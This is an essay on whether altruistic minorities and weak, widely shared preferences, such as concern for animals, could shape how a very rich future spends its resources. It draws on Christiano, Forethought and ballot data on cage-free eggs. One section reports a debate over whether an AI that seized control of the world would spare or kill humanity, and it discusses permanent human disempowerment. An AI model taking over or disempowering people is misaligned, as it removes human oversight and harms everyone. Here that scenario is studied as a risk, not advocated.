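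Other owners might also create experience on purpose. Dickens (2025), in *Will Welfareans Get to Experience the Future?*, uses "Welfareans" for whatever beings would have the best experiences, and he doubts they are anything like humans. He thinks they will get only a tiny percentage of the available space because other groups will take the rest. He says most people may want only a small part of it and would happily leave the remainder to Welfareans, but some want to fill the universe, and he expects most of those people to want it full of something else, such as their own descendants, humans in general or members of their church.

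In its essay on convergence and compromise, Forethought makes a rough guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences, who always want more, as among people in general. If 1% of all people are altruists, they would make up 10% of those with linear preferences, and the other 90% would want more of something else.

What that something else is matters a great deal. Shrines to their owner and galaxies kept as trophies reduce what is left for Welfareans without reducing k, because they contain no experience, but copies of oneself and crowds of descendants do contain it. Suppose a tenth of the 990's wealth belongs to people who fill their space with ordinary happy minds, which are a fifth as efficient as Welfareans, and the rest produces no experience. Then k is 50, and the ten account for only a third of the total. One rival group of this kind is enough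 to deprive them of their majority, even if everything else produces no experience. Dickens's worry is therefore serious for Christiano's claim, although it is weaker if the rivals mostly want territory.

### Whether more minds mean more value

Designing one wonderful hour and simulating it many times might be the way to produce a huge amount of good experience with the fewest resources. David Manheim, one of Dickens's readers, denied that simulating the same experience a billion times is a billion times better than simulating it once. If he is right, a minority that relies on copies gets far less value from its resources than the formula implies.

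Both the view that exact copies of a mind add nothing and the view that they add value have odd consequences. If copies add nothing, torturing a thousand identical minds is no worse than torturing one. Anyone who thinks they do add value has to say what counts as a second copy. Manheim suggested that this leads to giving a computer more moral weight because its wires are thicker, since a thick wire could be seen as two thin ones side by side. Another reader, Toby Crisford, was confident that copies have no value, but became much less sure when he noticed that this seems to conflict with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the universe keeps branching into slightly different versions. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether a copy of a mind is a new person or the same person running twice.

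Dickens disagreed with Manheim but thought the dispute made little difference, because nobody has to use exact copies. He guessed that the reachable universe could hold 10^40 beings who all have different experiences, with the worst only slightly worse than the best. This seems a good answer to someone who objects only to exact duplicates, since giving each mind its own memories and surroundings should take few extra resources. It is less convincing to someone who values variety itself. For that person, the billionth version of bliss may be worth little more than another copy, and the varied lives of the other 990 people could be worth more than their small quantity of experience suggests.

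Some people also deny that creating a happy being makes the world better. Shulman and Bostrom quote the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people." On that view, the ten could produce 91% of all experience and add nothing of value. Few people accept the strict version, because it implies that we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of generations who don't exist yet. Milder versions, which give some extra weight to people who already exist, would reduce the minority's contribution but not eliminate it.

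### Cheap suffering and cheap offsets

Whatever lets a small share of resources produce a lot of happiness might also let it produce a lot of suffering. According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium*, Carl Shulman coined "hedonium" in 2012 for resources arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and "dolorium" for the equivalent with pain. He assumed by default that the two would be equally energy-efficient. Knutsson replied that even if they were, the hardware for pain might be cheaper or easier to design. Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* questions whether pleasure and pain are symmetrical. If pleasure is mainly relief from needs and desires, complete contentment may be the best possible experience, in which case no pleasure would be as good as the worst pain is bad.

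If Shulman's assumption is right, the formula applies equally to suffering. If one of the 990 used his single unit of resources to create suffering with a k of 1,000, he would produce 1,000 units of it, slightly more than all the experience of the 989 others. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect much less deliberate suffering than deliberate happiness, because far more people wish others well than wish them harm, though they note that someone might create suffering for strategic reasons as well as from sadism. Shulman and Bostrom would make preventing such suffering part of any compromise about the future, since humanity can thrive without extremely bad lives.

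Most suffering would probably have a more ordinary cause, such as someone running a violent game whose characters really feel pain. Shulman pointed out that such a person is using his resources for entertainment, so they produce much less pain than they could. A passionate minority could therefore use a small amount of hedonium to offset a far greater quantity of unpleasant simulations, much as people buy carbon offsets for their flights. If those simulations took up 100 of the society's 1,000 units of resources and produced one unit of suffering per unit of resources, the ten could produce an equal amount of happiness with a tenth of one unit, or 1% of what they own.

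The offset is remarkably cheap, but it doesn't help the characters in the game. A good carbon offset removes as much gas as the flight emitted, which protects the people the warming would have harmed, whereas creating a happy mind elsewhere leaves the characters in pain. The offset makes up for their pain only if one being's pleasure can cancel another's agony, and many people think it can't. Someone who cares about caged hens because of what happens to those hens would not be satisfied by happiness elsewhere. Shulman also expected game makers to use "perfect actor" programs, which would enjoy pretending to be in pain. These would prevent the suffering, but the person running the game has to agree to use them, whereas the ten can buy offsets without asking anyone.

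### Most of the experience, little of the control

Suppose the premises hold and k is 1,000. The ten can then say truthfully that 91% of all experience exists because of them. They still have no say over the other 99% of the resources. They can't close their neighbours' farms or switch off their simulations, and if society decides by majority vote, the 990 can ban whatever the ten are building. (The balance would change if the new minds could vote, which raises problems of its own.)

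It also doesn't follow that the future is nearly as good as it could be. The table shows the society's total experience alongside the total it would have if everyone used their resources as the ten do.

| k | Experience due to the ten | Total, as a share of what was possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% |
| 10 | 9% | 11% |
| 99 | 50% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 1.1% |

The more efficient the ten are, the larger the share of the total they produce, and the more the society loses because the other 990 do something else. Christiano's claim that altruists with 1% of resources would create most of the value is therefore compatible with Dickens's prediction that the future will be less than 1% as good as it could have been.

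If a minority produces 1,000 times as much experience per unit of resources as everyone else (k = 1,000), it needs only about 0.1% of all resources to produce half of all experience. Assuming that value is linear in resources, it needs about 50% to make the future "mostly great", which Forethought defines as having at least half the value of the best future that humanity could feasibly achieve.

Shulman and Bostrom consider giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% of resources and humans the remaining 0.01%. Someone who wants to maximize total welfare would find this almost perfect. Ordinary people might find it at least 90% as good as owning everything, because 0.01% would still make them vastly richer than anyone is today. If the shares were reversed, ordinary people would be slightly better off, but at a k of 1,000, total welfare would fall to about a thousandth of its maximum.

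## What a weak preference is worth when its holder becomes very rich

However efficient the ten devoted people become, the other 990 still own 99% of the society's resources. They would rather animals did well, but they always have something more pressing to buy. Forethought's essay on convergence and compromise describes how such people might come to spend heavily on a cause without caring about it more than they do now.

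Most of a person's wants for herself can be fully satisfied. Her preferences about the wider world tend to be satisfied more slowly, because there is usually another creature to help. Beyond some level of wealth, she satisfies her preferences more by spending each additional unit of resources on the wider world than on herself. Forethought expects the people who decide how society goes after AGI to be millions or even billions of times richer than we are. With that much money, someone with even a weak preference for promoting the good would want to spend almost all of it that way.

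### The arithmetic for one person

Take one of the 990. Let x be what she spends on herself and g what she spends on animals, both in multiples of her present income. Suppose her utility, a number for how well the result satisfies her preferences, is

ln(x) + a·g.

The logarithm makes every doubling of personal spending worth the same to her, so when she spends x on herself, the next unit is worth 1/x. A unit spent on animals is always worth a. If a is 1/1,000, a little extra money at her present income is worth 1,000 times as much to her spent on herself as spent on animals. In a footnote, Forethought gives the general form f(x) + y, where f can be any function that flattens out.

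She does best to spend on herself until x reaches 1/a, or 1,000, because up to that point 1/x is greater than a. She gives everything above that to animals. At 1,000 times her present income she still gives them nothing, but she gives half her income at 2,000 times, 90% at 10,000 times, and 99.9% at a million times.

Giving away 99.9% of her wealth leaves her better off by her own standards. If she kept the whole million for herself, her utility would be 13.8. If she gave away all but 1,000 units, she would get 6.9 from her own comforts and 999 from helping animals.

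A weaker concern delays the switch but doesn't prevent it. If *a* is one in a million, she starts giving when her income is a million times what it is now. If incomes grow by 2% a year, a thousandfold rise takes about 350 years, so a concern a thousand times weaker takes effect about 350 years later. The switch also comes later if the value of extra personal spending falls more slowly. If personal spending is worth its square root, as in the example from Forethought's 2026 essay, a person whose *a* is 1/1,000 gives nothing until she is 250,000 times richer.

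At present, this kind of person gives nothing on her own. If everyone in the society of 1,000 became 10,000 times richer, the 990 with this modest preference would give animals 8.9 million units, while the ten devoted people could give at most 100,000. The 990 would then give nearly 90 times as much as the devoted minority could, even without an arrangement to pay jointly.

### People who never make the switch

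The result depends on her concern for animals being linear. Suppose instead that spending on animals has diminishing returns, just as spending on herself does, so that her utility is ln(x) + a·ln(g). She then gives animals the same share of her income however rich she gets, about 0.1% if a is 1/1,000. People who tithe behave this way, giving a tenth of their income whatever they earn.

In other cases her concern for animals is linear, but she has a stronger linear desire, such as for more copies of herself. If a unit spent on copies is worth 1/500 to her, she spends her first 500 units on ordinary comforts and the rest on copies, so animals get nothing however rich she becomes.

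| Income (today = 1) | Linear concern for animals | Fixed fraction | Stronger linear want for copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% |

If a very rich person has two linear wants, meaning that she values each extra dollar spent on them as much as the last, she will spend all her surplus on the stronger one, even if it is only slightly stronger. That want need not be selfish. She might care a little more about the glory of her church or the number of great paintings than about animals. Rivalry can also absorb any amount of money. If two people each want more galaxy-sized art installations than the other, every purchase by one gives the other a reason to buy more. Forethought expects a larger share of resources to go to altruistic ends in future, but for these reasons doesn't think the argument shows that most will.

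The table understates what a person who gives a fixed fraction of her income could achieve. If her income grew a millionfold, 0.1% of it would be 1,000 times her entire present income. That may be enough for a goal with a fixed cost, such as freeing every caged animal. The share still matters to someone whose concern for animals is linear, meaning she values each extra dollar spent on them as much as the last, because she would count the other 99.9% as a loss.

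### What rich people and rich countries do

Billionaires are the closest thing we have to a test. The roughly 3,000 billionaires hold $16 trillion, which at a 5% return would give them an average income of over $250 million a year, about 5,000 times an income of $50,000. Someone with that average billionaire income and *a* = 1/1,000 would give away 80% of it. Forethought estimates that billionaires give about $50 billion a year, or 6% of their income. It also finds very little correlation between people's wealth and the proportion they give, and suspects the correlation may be negative within rich countries. This is roughly the pattern we would see if people gave a fixed fraction.

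The 6% figure is of limited use because most of a billionaire's income goes back into investments, some of which may pay for gifts later. Forethought puts giving at perhaps 20–50% of what billionaires spend, which is much closer to what the satiation argument predicts. The estimate of total giving starts from the $190 billion that people with more than $30 million gave in 2022, and attributes a quarter of it to billionaires because they hold about a quarter of that group's wealth. This assumes that billionaires give the same proportion of their wealth as the rest of the group, so the estimate also can't show whether that proportion rises with wealth.

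So far, the main effect of growing wealth on animals has been that people eat more of them. Forethought notes a vast increase in meat consumption, and spending on animals' behalf hasn't kept pace. One participant in the *AGI & Animals Symposium* noted that the world spends very little on improving animal welfare compared with the size of the meat industry. Lewis Bollard, who makes grants for farm animal welfare, argues in *What could AI mean for animals?* that the world could already afford to end factory farming many times over and chooses not to.

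This record is bad news for the next few decades, but it barely weakens the long-run argument. Average income has risen perhaps fifteenfold in two centuries. Someone who won't give until she is 1,000 times richer will spend a fifteenfold rise on herself, including on meat. The record does show that most people's concern is not strong enough to outweigh their other wants at incomes like ours.

Many improvements could come well before people run out of personal wants. Woolley's median shopper, for example, would pay about a tenth of the markup on cage-free eggs. If money's value to her follows the logarithm above, the amount she will pay for the same benefit rises in proportion to her income. She would start buying cage-free eggs once she was about ten times richer, which takes around 115 years at 2% growth. She would still have other uses for the money, but each dollar would matter less to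 her.

### Whether cheap substitutes for meat would be enough

Most people who eat meat don't want the suffering that comes with it. Cultivated meat, which producers grow from animal cells without raising an animal, might let them have meat without that suffering. If it tasted as good and cost no more, even a very slight concern for animals should be enough to make them choose it. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* adds the engineering argument that it would be very surprising if the best design for a chair could suffer, and only slightly less surprising if the best way to make meat required a brain, since a brain uses energy and doesn't improve the meat.

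*AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* disputes this. AI that could make cultivated meat cheap would also make animals cheap to raise, because robots could build and run the barns and breeders could use the same advances in biology. Both kinds of meat might end up costing little more than the crops that go into them. Cultivated beef could still have an edge, since cattle turn a lot of feed into bones and body heat. Shrimp need less than two kilograms of feed per kilogram of growth, so cultivation would have much less waste to eliminate.

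In a very rich society, the difference in price would hardly matter anyway. A millionaire who could buy a year's supply of animal meat for $10 or cultivated meat for $10.25 would choose whichever he preferred. According to the essay, only 13% of consumers would prefer cultivated meat if it were available now. The essay gives an 80% chance that AI makes cultivated meat possible and a 40% chance that this or another method without living animals then supplies most meat, or 32% overall. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog also gives the first step 80% but is more optimistic that people will want to eat such meat, and so gives the second step 70%, or 56% overall.

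As people get richer, expense therefore no longer stops them from acting on a weak concern for animals, but the savings that might have persuaded everyone else to switch no longer matter either. The outcome then depends on whether slight concern for animals outweighs attachment to "real" meat, and getting richer doesn't obviously favour either. Judging by the 13%, the attachment seems stronger at the moment, but few people have ever tasted cultivated meat, so their grandchildren may not feel the same.

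Meat substitutes face obstacles besides taste. Several US states have banned the sale of cultivated meat. *AI does not absolve us of helping animals* recounts an August 2025 interview in which Bollard expected cultural and political barriers even to excellent substitutes. As one reader of the essay on factory farms pointed out, people also keep animals for fur, experiments and pet food, and a perfect artificial steak would not end those uses.

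A rich society could instead keep its animals and treat them well. Farms treat animals badly largely because treating them well costs money, and as societies grow richer that cost shrinks towards zero as a share of their wealth. This seems more likely than a general conversion to cultivated meat, since people would give up almost nothing they care about. People who feel nostalgic about farming usually picture cows in a meadow, not in sheds. Meadows take up land, though, and land may not become cheap the way robots and buildings do.

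The meat industry's record is discouraging. Bollard observes that the industry quickly adopted antibiotics and mechanised slaughter but has largely shunned a vaccine that replaces surgical castration and a method of sexing chicks before they hatch. Shoppers rarely know whether a farm uses the vaccine or the sexing method. They can't act on a slight concern for animals without that information, so wealth would probably have to work through laws or trustworthy labels.

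*The future will be weirder than that* argues that either AI progress slows down or the world becomes so strange that factory farming has no place in it. Settlers on other planets, for instance, may be machines that need no food. But one reader of the essay on factory farms thought there was about a 15% chance that only biological brains can be conscious, in which case settlers might seed other planets with biological life.

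If farming does disappear, rich people with a weak preference for nature could still greatly harm animals. Suppose the person whose a is 1/1,000 cares about wilderness rather than welfare. If her income grows a millionfold, she spends 99.9% of it on forests and reefs, perhaps across many planets. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* raises the same worry about spreading wild animals as the March 2026 debate. Its author also wants nature reserves throughout the universe, and thinks they could be free of suffering, but only if someone designs them that way.

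### An AI that cares slightly about people

People might one day depend on someone else's slight concern, as animals depend on ours. If a powerful AI took control of the world and cared mainly about something unrelated to humans, but also cared about humans a tiny bit, it might spare them because doing so would take only a tiny share of its resources. A billionaire who cared slightly about hens might pay for better henhouses for the same reason.

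In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that a completely indifferent AI would kill everyone, if only by using the Sun's energy for something else. Christiano replied in the comments that it mattered whether the AI would care slightly. He guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, so even a tiny preference for or against killing people would decide whether it did so. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and he thought most societies would spend far more than that on odd goals, such as respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50%. His main worry was that warring AIs might take resources from humans to gain a few days' advantage.

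In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only about 0.000000045% of the sunlight by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault won't send you $77. The comparison isn't quite fair, since billions of strangers could ask him for the same amount, and he presumably spends more than $77 on many things he cares about only slightly. But it does show that Arnault has to want to give you the money, not just be able to afford it.

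Soares thinks that getting an AI to care about people even slightly is almost as hard as getting it to share human values completely. He and Yudkowsky explain why in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect an AI to have something that only resembles concern for humans, distorted by its other preferences. It might preserve people but edit them to its taste, much as conservationists might edit the parasites out of nature if they could. It might also decide that nearly all living things count equally as people, and build a paradise for nematodes. The hopeful view assumes instead that the AI has a full set of human values at a low weight, and acts on them once its other wants are satisfied.

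Christiano is more convincing about how little a very rich AI would have to give up to satisfy a weak preference. His reply that minds tend to have messy preferences, with many ways to care a little, is also a good reason not to be sure that an AI would care about nothing human. But Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the small sacrifice only helps if the AI wants something close to what people want for themselves. Even then, people might get very little. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* presents it as a likely outcome that humanity survives in comfort on a tiny part of what it could have had. Something similar happened to horses when the car replaced them. As Soares notes, far fewer remain, and those are there because some people enjoy having them around.

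## Weak preferences that many people share

A woman who cares slightly about animals may have to become a thousand times richer before she spends anything on them by herself. She might spend something much sooner if everyone who shares her concern did the same. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman (1962) described the same problem with poverty. The sight of poverty distressed him, so he benefited equally from its relief whoever paid for it. Many people might therefore contribute "provided everyone else did", but refuse to give as much without that assurance. In a small community, neighbours can put pressure on anyone who holds back. Friedman thought this was much harder in large, impersonal societies, so he accepted a tax-funded minimum income, although he opposed most of what governments do.

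### Nobles and peasants

Christiano (2020) named such goods in *Moral public goods* and illustrated them with a kingdom of 1,000 nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares roughly as much about himself as about all the peasants combined. Everyone's welfare grows with the logarithm of income, so an extra coin does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble.

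A noble who gives one coin to a peasant helps the peasant 10,000 times as much as he hurts himself, but he cares a million times less about the peasant than about himself. The gift is therefore worth only a hundredth of a coin to him, so he keeps the coin. If a tax takes one coin from each of 1,000 nobles, he still loses only one, but the peasants receive 1,000. That is worth ten coins to him, so he supports the tax.

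Christiano notes that the nobles would prefer even a 90% income tax, shared out equally, to no tax at all. Their preference for it is slight, and they would most like a rate of about 45%, which cuts a noble's income from 10,000 to 5,500 and raises a peasant's from 1 to 5.5. Christiano argues for redistribution of around 50% rather than 99%.

Christiano was answering David Friedman, who had argued that if almost everyone wants to feed the hungry, someone will do it without a politician's help. In Christiano's imagined kingdom, every noble wants the peasants to have more, but none of them gives anything.

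### When paying together is worth it

The 990 mildly concerned people in the society of 1,000 are in the nobles' position. Suppose each of them values a unit spent on animals at a hundredth of a unit spent on herself. If she pays one unit alone, she gives up 1 and gets back 0.01. If all 990 pay one unit, each gives up 1 and gets back 9.9, so they all gain.

If each of the 990 people values a unit for animals at a thousandth of a unit for herself, the joint payment gives her 0.99 units of value for every unit she gives up. Each would be slightly worse off, so they fund nothing. They would break even if each valued a unit for animals at 1/990 of a unit for herself.

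Joint payment therefore makes a difference to anyone whose concern is between 1/990 and 1. Someone above that range would pay alone, and someone below it wouldn't pay even if everyone else did. One of Christiano's readers suspected that he had picked an unusual case where people are just charitable enough to vote for a tax but not to give, but the range widens with the number of payers. In a country of 100 million taxpayers, the top of the range is 100 million times the bottom.

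People who share a weak preference can also start giving much sooner if they pay jointly. The person in the last section whose concern for animals is worth 1/1,000 needs about 350 years of economic growth before she gives anything on her own. If the 990 pay jointly, she starts to give once her income has risen by about 1%, which takes six months.

This works suspiciously well. If her concern were worth 1/100 instead, she would vote for a tax that took 90% of her present income and spent it on animals, and nobody votes like that. Most people's concern must be either much weaker or satiable, meaning that they want the worst cruelty to stop and lose interest after that.

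### How 10 billion people would spend $100 trillion

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) extends the idea to a very rich future. Its main case has $100 trillion of wealth, and each person's utility is

√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g.

Here x is her spending on ordinary goods and y is her spending on copies of herself, valued as in the earlier example. The variable g is everyone's total spending on a good they all value, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people. She values a dollar spent on copies five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

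| Who owns the $100 trillion | Ordinary goods | Copies of the owners | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Nearly all of it | $0 |
| 10 billion people deciding separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people paying jointly | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Once she has spent x dollars on ordinary goods, the next dollar of them is worth 1/(2√x), which falls to 0.025 at $400. After that, copies are the better purchase. A single owner and a person with $10,000 both spend $400 on ordinary goods and the rest on copies.

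Under joint payment, each of the others gives a dollar for every dollar she gives, so each dollar from her puts $10 billion into the shared good. That is worth 0.05 to her, twice as much as a dollar spent on copies. She therefore spends nothing on copies and cuts her ordinary spending to $100, where another dollar of it would also be worth 0.05. Her utility rises from 260 to 505.

The outcome depends heavily on how many people own the wealth. If 4 billion people owned the same $100 trillion, each would value a joint dollar at 0.02, less than a dollar's worth of copies, so they would spend nothing on the shared good. Forethought thinks people may well value their private projects a few thousand or a few million times as much as shared ones, and that a few billion times is somewhat plausible. It therefore favours spreading power among a very large number of people.

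Above the threshold, how much people care about the shared good barely affects its share of total spending. If everyone in the example cared ten times as much, that share would rise only from 99% to 99.99%.

### Why spreading wealth can backfire

In that example, neither a single owner nor 10 billion separate owners spend anything on the shared good, because their desire for copies never runs out. If private wants can be fully satisfied, dividing the wealth among people who don't coordinate can make things worse.

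Suppose the society of 1,000 people has become 100,000 times richer and owns 100 million units. Each person values spending on herself at the square root of the amount spent, and values each unit spent on animals at 1/10,000. A person acting alone would spend 25 million units on herself before giving any away.

| Who owns the 100 million units | Spent on the owners | Spent on animals |
|---|---|---|
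| One person | 25 million | 75 million |
| 1,000 people deciding separately | 100 million | 0 |
| 1,000 people paying jointly | 25,000 | 99.975 million |

A single owner runs out of good ways to spend the money on herself, but 1,000 separate owners don't, because each has only 100,000 units. When they pay jointly, each keeps 25 units, still 25 times today's income, and contributes the rest.

Forethought finds the same order for a family of utility functions, but not for all of them. If each person insists on first having a fixed amount for herself, and wants nothing more for herself after that, 1,000 owners keep 1,000 times as much as a single owner would. The single owner therefore leaves slightly more for animals, even if the 1,000 coordinate perfectly.

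That is a weak argument for concentrating wealth, because everyone in these examples cares equally about animals. A real sole owner might not care at all, and then the animals would get nothing.

### Getting everyone to pay

With concern at 1/100, each of the 990 people values the other 989 payments at 9.89, whether or not she pays too. Paying her own unit costs her 1 and adds 0.01, so she is 0.99 better off keeping it, whatever the others do. If they all reason this way, nobody pays, and each misses the net gain of 8.9 she would have had if everyone had paid.

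Sellers of some public goods can exclude people who don't pay. Harbour fees may once have paid for lighthouses, for example, because a ship that avoided the fee couldn't use the harbour. This doesn't work for moral goods. A person who wants hens out of cages gets what she wants as soon as they are out, whether or not she paid.

Governments solve the problem by taxing everyone, but then people who don't value the good also pay for it, and a minority's favourite public good may get nothing. Social norms are less coercive, but Forethought doubts that they work in communities of more than a few hundred or a few thousand people. Norms can also end up promoting arbitrary goals, and they are hard to renegotiate.

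Voluntary contracts look more promising, because they bind only those who sign. Under an assurance contract, people pay only if enough others sign too. If everyone must sign, nobody can free-ride, but one person who refuses out of spite or confusion blocks the contract. If only 90% must sign, each person has a reason not to sign and to hope that the others will reach 90% without her.

Forethought modelled a contract that closely resembles the problem of the 990. A thousand people each value a dollar spent on the shared good at one cent, and every signer pays a dollar if at least 900 sign. Success would give each signer $9 of value for $1. But in equilibrium each person has about an 89.5% chance of signing, and the contract succeeds only a third of the time. With 100 million people who value a dollar spent on the good at a thousandth of a dollar of private spending, it succeeds 99% of the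 time. If they value it at a hundred-thousandth, it succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts, although each signer would get $900 of value for $1.

Some economists propose paying signers a small sum if the contract fails, but people would still be tempted to free-ride because the contract might succeed without them. Quadratic funding, which matches people's donations, needs someone outside the group to supply the matching money. Saijo and Yamato proved in 2010 that, within some classes of one-shot schemes, no voluntary arrangement can guarantee that everyone contributes. Forethought has spent less time on schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who paid in earlier rounds.

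The models assume that people contribute only when they benefit from doing so, which is too pessimistic about people today. Public goods sometimes appear without coercion, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats the explanation as a separate topic. But advanced technology might make free riding worse. If people could edit their own preferences, someone who expected to be asked to help pay for animal welfare could stop caring about animals beforehand. She would then honestly refuse, and the animals might still get the help she used to want for them. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to pay. Forethought concludes that governments with the power to tax are the best method available.

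It also discusses a stranger method, evidential cooperation in large worlds. The universe may contain vast numbers of beings who reason much as we do but are too far away for us to affect. According to evidential decision theory, a person should treat her choice as evidence about what such beings choose. If she spends a dollar on copies of herself, they probably spend theirs on copies of themselves, which are worth nothing to her. If she spends it on something they all value, they probably do the same, and Forethought suggests that more than 10³⁰ dollars could go to the shared good for every dollar of hers. She can't free-ride by keeping her money, because that would be evidence that the others keep theirs. The argument applies even to a dictator who owns the planet. However, it relies on a disputed theory of rational choice, and Forethought's writers disagree about how large the multiplier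 is.

### What people might agree to fund

Coordination gets people more of a shared good for each dollar they give. But that won't lead them to give more if they donate a fixed fraction of their income to good causes whatever those causes can achieve, as many seem to do now.

People who do respond may prefer to coordinate with a smaller group. In Forethought's example, a nationalist values a unit spent on copies of himself at 1, a unit spent on his nation at 0.01 and a unit spent on the good that all humanity shares at 0.0001. A deal with a billion fellow nationalists is worth 10 million to him for every unit he gives. A deal with all 10 billion people is worth only 1 million, so he chooses the deal with the nationalists. Animals can't vote in any nation, and spending on them could easily lose funding in this way to causes that fewer people share but each person values more.

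The shared good might also be worthless or harmful. Forethought mentions excessive punishment of wrongdoers, which it considers bad, and enormous nature reserves in space, which it considers worthless. It would rather people spent the money on themselves than on either. Someone who thinks most wild animals have bad lives would consider the reserves bad too. People might also agree to create happy human-like minds when other minds would benefit more from the same resources.

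### What people vote for and what they buy

California's 2018 vote for cage-free eggs is one test of the idea. The measure passed by a certified 7,551,434 votes to 4,499,702, or 62.7% in favour (Ballotpedia, *California Proposition 12, Farm Animal Confinement Initiative (2018)*). A measure against cages had also passed in 2008, with 63.5%. Before the 2008 vote, less than 10% of California's egg sales were cage-free or organic (Malone, 2016).

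Vukina and colleagues mention another case besides hens. In a 1976 Michigan referendum, 64% voted to require refundable deposits on drinks containers, although returnable containers made up less than 15% of beer purchases and less than 25% of soft-drink purchases at the time.

Californians don't seem to have felt misled about the cost of such laws, which is some evidence against the possibility that voters don't realise the laws cost them anything. The fiscal statement in the California Secretary of State (2018) summary of Proposition 12 covered lost tax revenue and up to $10 million a year for enforcement, but not the price of eggs. Malone estimates that the 2008 law, once in force, raised the price of a dozen eggs by $0.48 to $1.08. Californians had paid those higher prices for several years when they passed the stricter Proposition 12 by almost the same margin, though the electorate had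 changed somewhat over the decade.

Swiss voters rejected a more demanding proposal in September 2022. It would have required all farms to meet at least the 2018 standards of Bio Suisse, the organic farmers' federation, and applied the same rules to imports, according to the Swiss government's *Factory Farming Initiative*. Food prices would have risen. Swissvotes, a database at the University of Bern, records that 62.9% voted no. Only the half-canton of Basel-Stadt had a majority in favour, according to Südostschweiz's *63 Prozent legen Nein zur Massentierhaltungsinitiative in die Urne* (2022).

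Although the initiative was defeated, the share of voters who supported it may still have been larger than the organic share of what people buy. Schweizer Bauer's *Wie wird die Massentierhaltungs-Initiative abschneiden?* (2022) reports that 7,670 of Switzerland's 49,000 or so farms were organic in 2021, or about 16%, while 37% of voters wanted to hold every farm to an organic standard. The share of farms is only a rough guide to what people buy, since farms differ in size and the Swiss also eat imported food.

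The defeat fits the theory reasonably well. People should support a joint payment less when it costs them more or achieves less, and Swiss opponents gave both reasons. gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse September 2022* (2022), based on a survey of 3,112 eligible voters, found that opponents thought Swiss law was already strict enough and didn't want to risk higher meat prices at a time of inflation. The proposal had been ahead in polls a little over a month before the vote. Some people probably changed their minds when they thought about the cost, although Swissvotes notes that opponents also dominated the newspaper advertising.

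American shoppers seem to like sharing the cost, too. Caputo (2023) found that 55% of consumers choose eggs mainly by price and don't distinguish caged from cage-free. Yet consumers preferred mandatory labels or subsidies for the transition to cage-free eggs over rules on how farmers house their hens. If the government had to impose such rules, they preferred a minimum cage size to a ban on conventional production.

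### Whether the size of the group matters

The theory more specifically predicts that joint payment should become more attractive as more people take part. Vukina and colleagues found that the gap between votes and purchases was wider in precincts where cage-free eggs carried a higher price premium, as their model predicts. But almost any theory would predict that a higher price reduces purchases, and a single statewide vote can't show what happens when the size of the group changes.

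Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment with real food and money, described in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*. Participants chose between snacks, including a cheaper cookie made with eggs from caged hens and a more expensive one made with cage-free eggs. They then voted on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for their whole group, which had roughly five or fifty members. Lusk, in *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, reports that about 80% of those who had chosen snacks with caged eggs voted for the ban. This rules out the explanation that voters and shoppers are simply different people. But the gap between votes and purchases was larger in the small groups, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

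The 80% figure is also hard to explain with the theory. In a group of five, the ban replaces at most five snacks. Someone who wouldn't pay the extra price for herself should therefore vote for the ban only if her concern per snack is between about a fifth of the extra price and all of it. It would be odd if 80% of buyers fell in that range.

Real electorates raise a similar doubt. Vukina and colleagues put Californian consumption at 12 billion eggs, or a billion dozen, a year. At about a dollar extra per dozen, converting the caged ones would cost roughly $900 million a year. Woolley's median voter valued the change in how the hens live at $17 a year, so a dollar spent on hens was worth about a fifty-millionth as much to her as a dollar spent on herself. If 40 million Californians each paid a dollar, each would come close to breaking even. In a state of seven million people, each would get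 only about 14 cents of value for a dollar paid, yet Massachusetts, which is about that size, adopted a similar law by ballot in 2016.

Foreign aid doesn't fit this explanation either. If relieving poverty abroad is a moral public good, we would expect large countries to give a larger share of their income, because each citizen's tax is matched by taxes from more people. A reader of Christiano's post pointed out that the largest shares, around 0.9% of national income, came from the United Arab Emirates, Norway, Luxembourg and Sweden, all countries with small populations.

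Lusk and his colleagues were left with the possibility that people have different preferences when they vote, and think more about the public interest than when they shop. Voters may also care more about whether their own state permits cages than about the number of hens inside them. Under either explanation, a weak concern for animals counts for more in a joint decision than in a supermarket. But the effect would be about as large among a thousand voters as among 10 billion, so it would be far smaller than the ten-billion-fold multiplier in Forethought's example.

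## Bargains between a committed minority and an indifferent majority

Votes and taxes help animals only when most people care about animals at least slightly. But ten devoted people can still bargain with neighbours who don't care at all, by offering them something else they want. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight poverty abroad and thinks animals don't matter morally, though he enjoys plenty of vegetarian dishes. They agree that she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty for as long as he eats no meat. Paul gives up a little convenience and raises several hundred dollars a year for the poor. Victoria roughly doubles how much she reduces animal suffering, at a modest cost.

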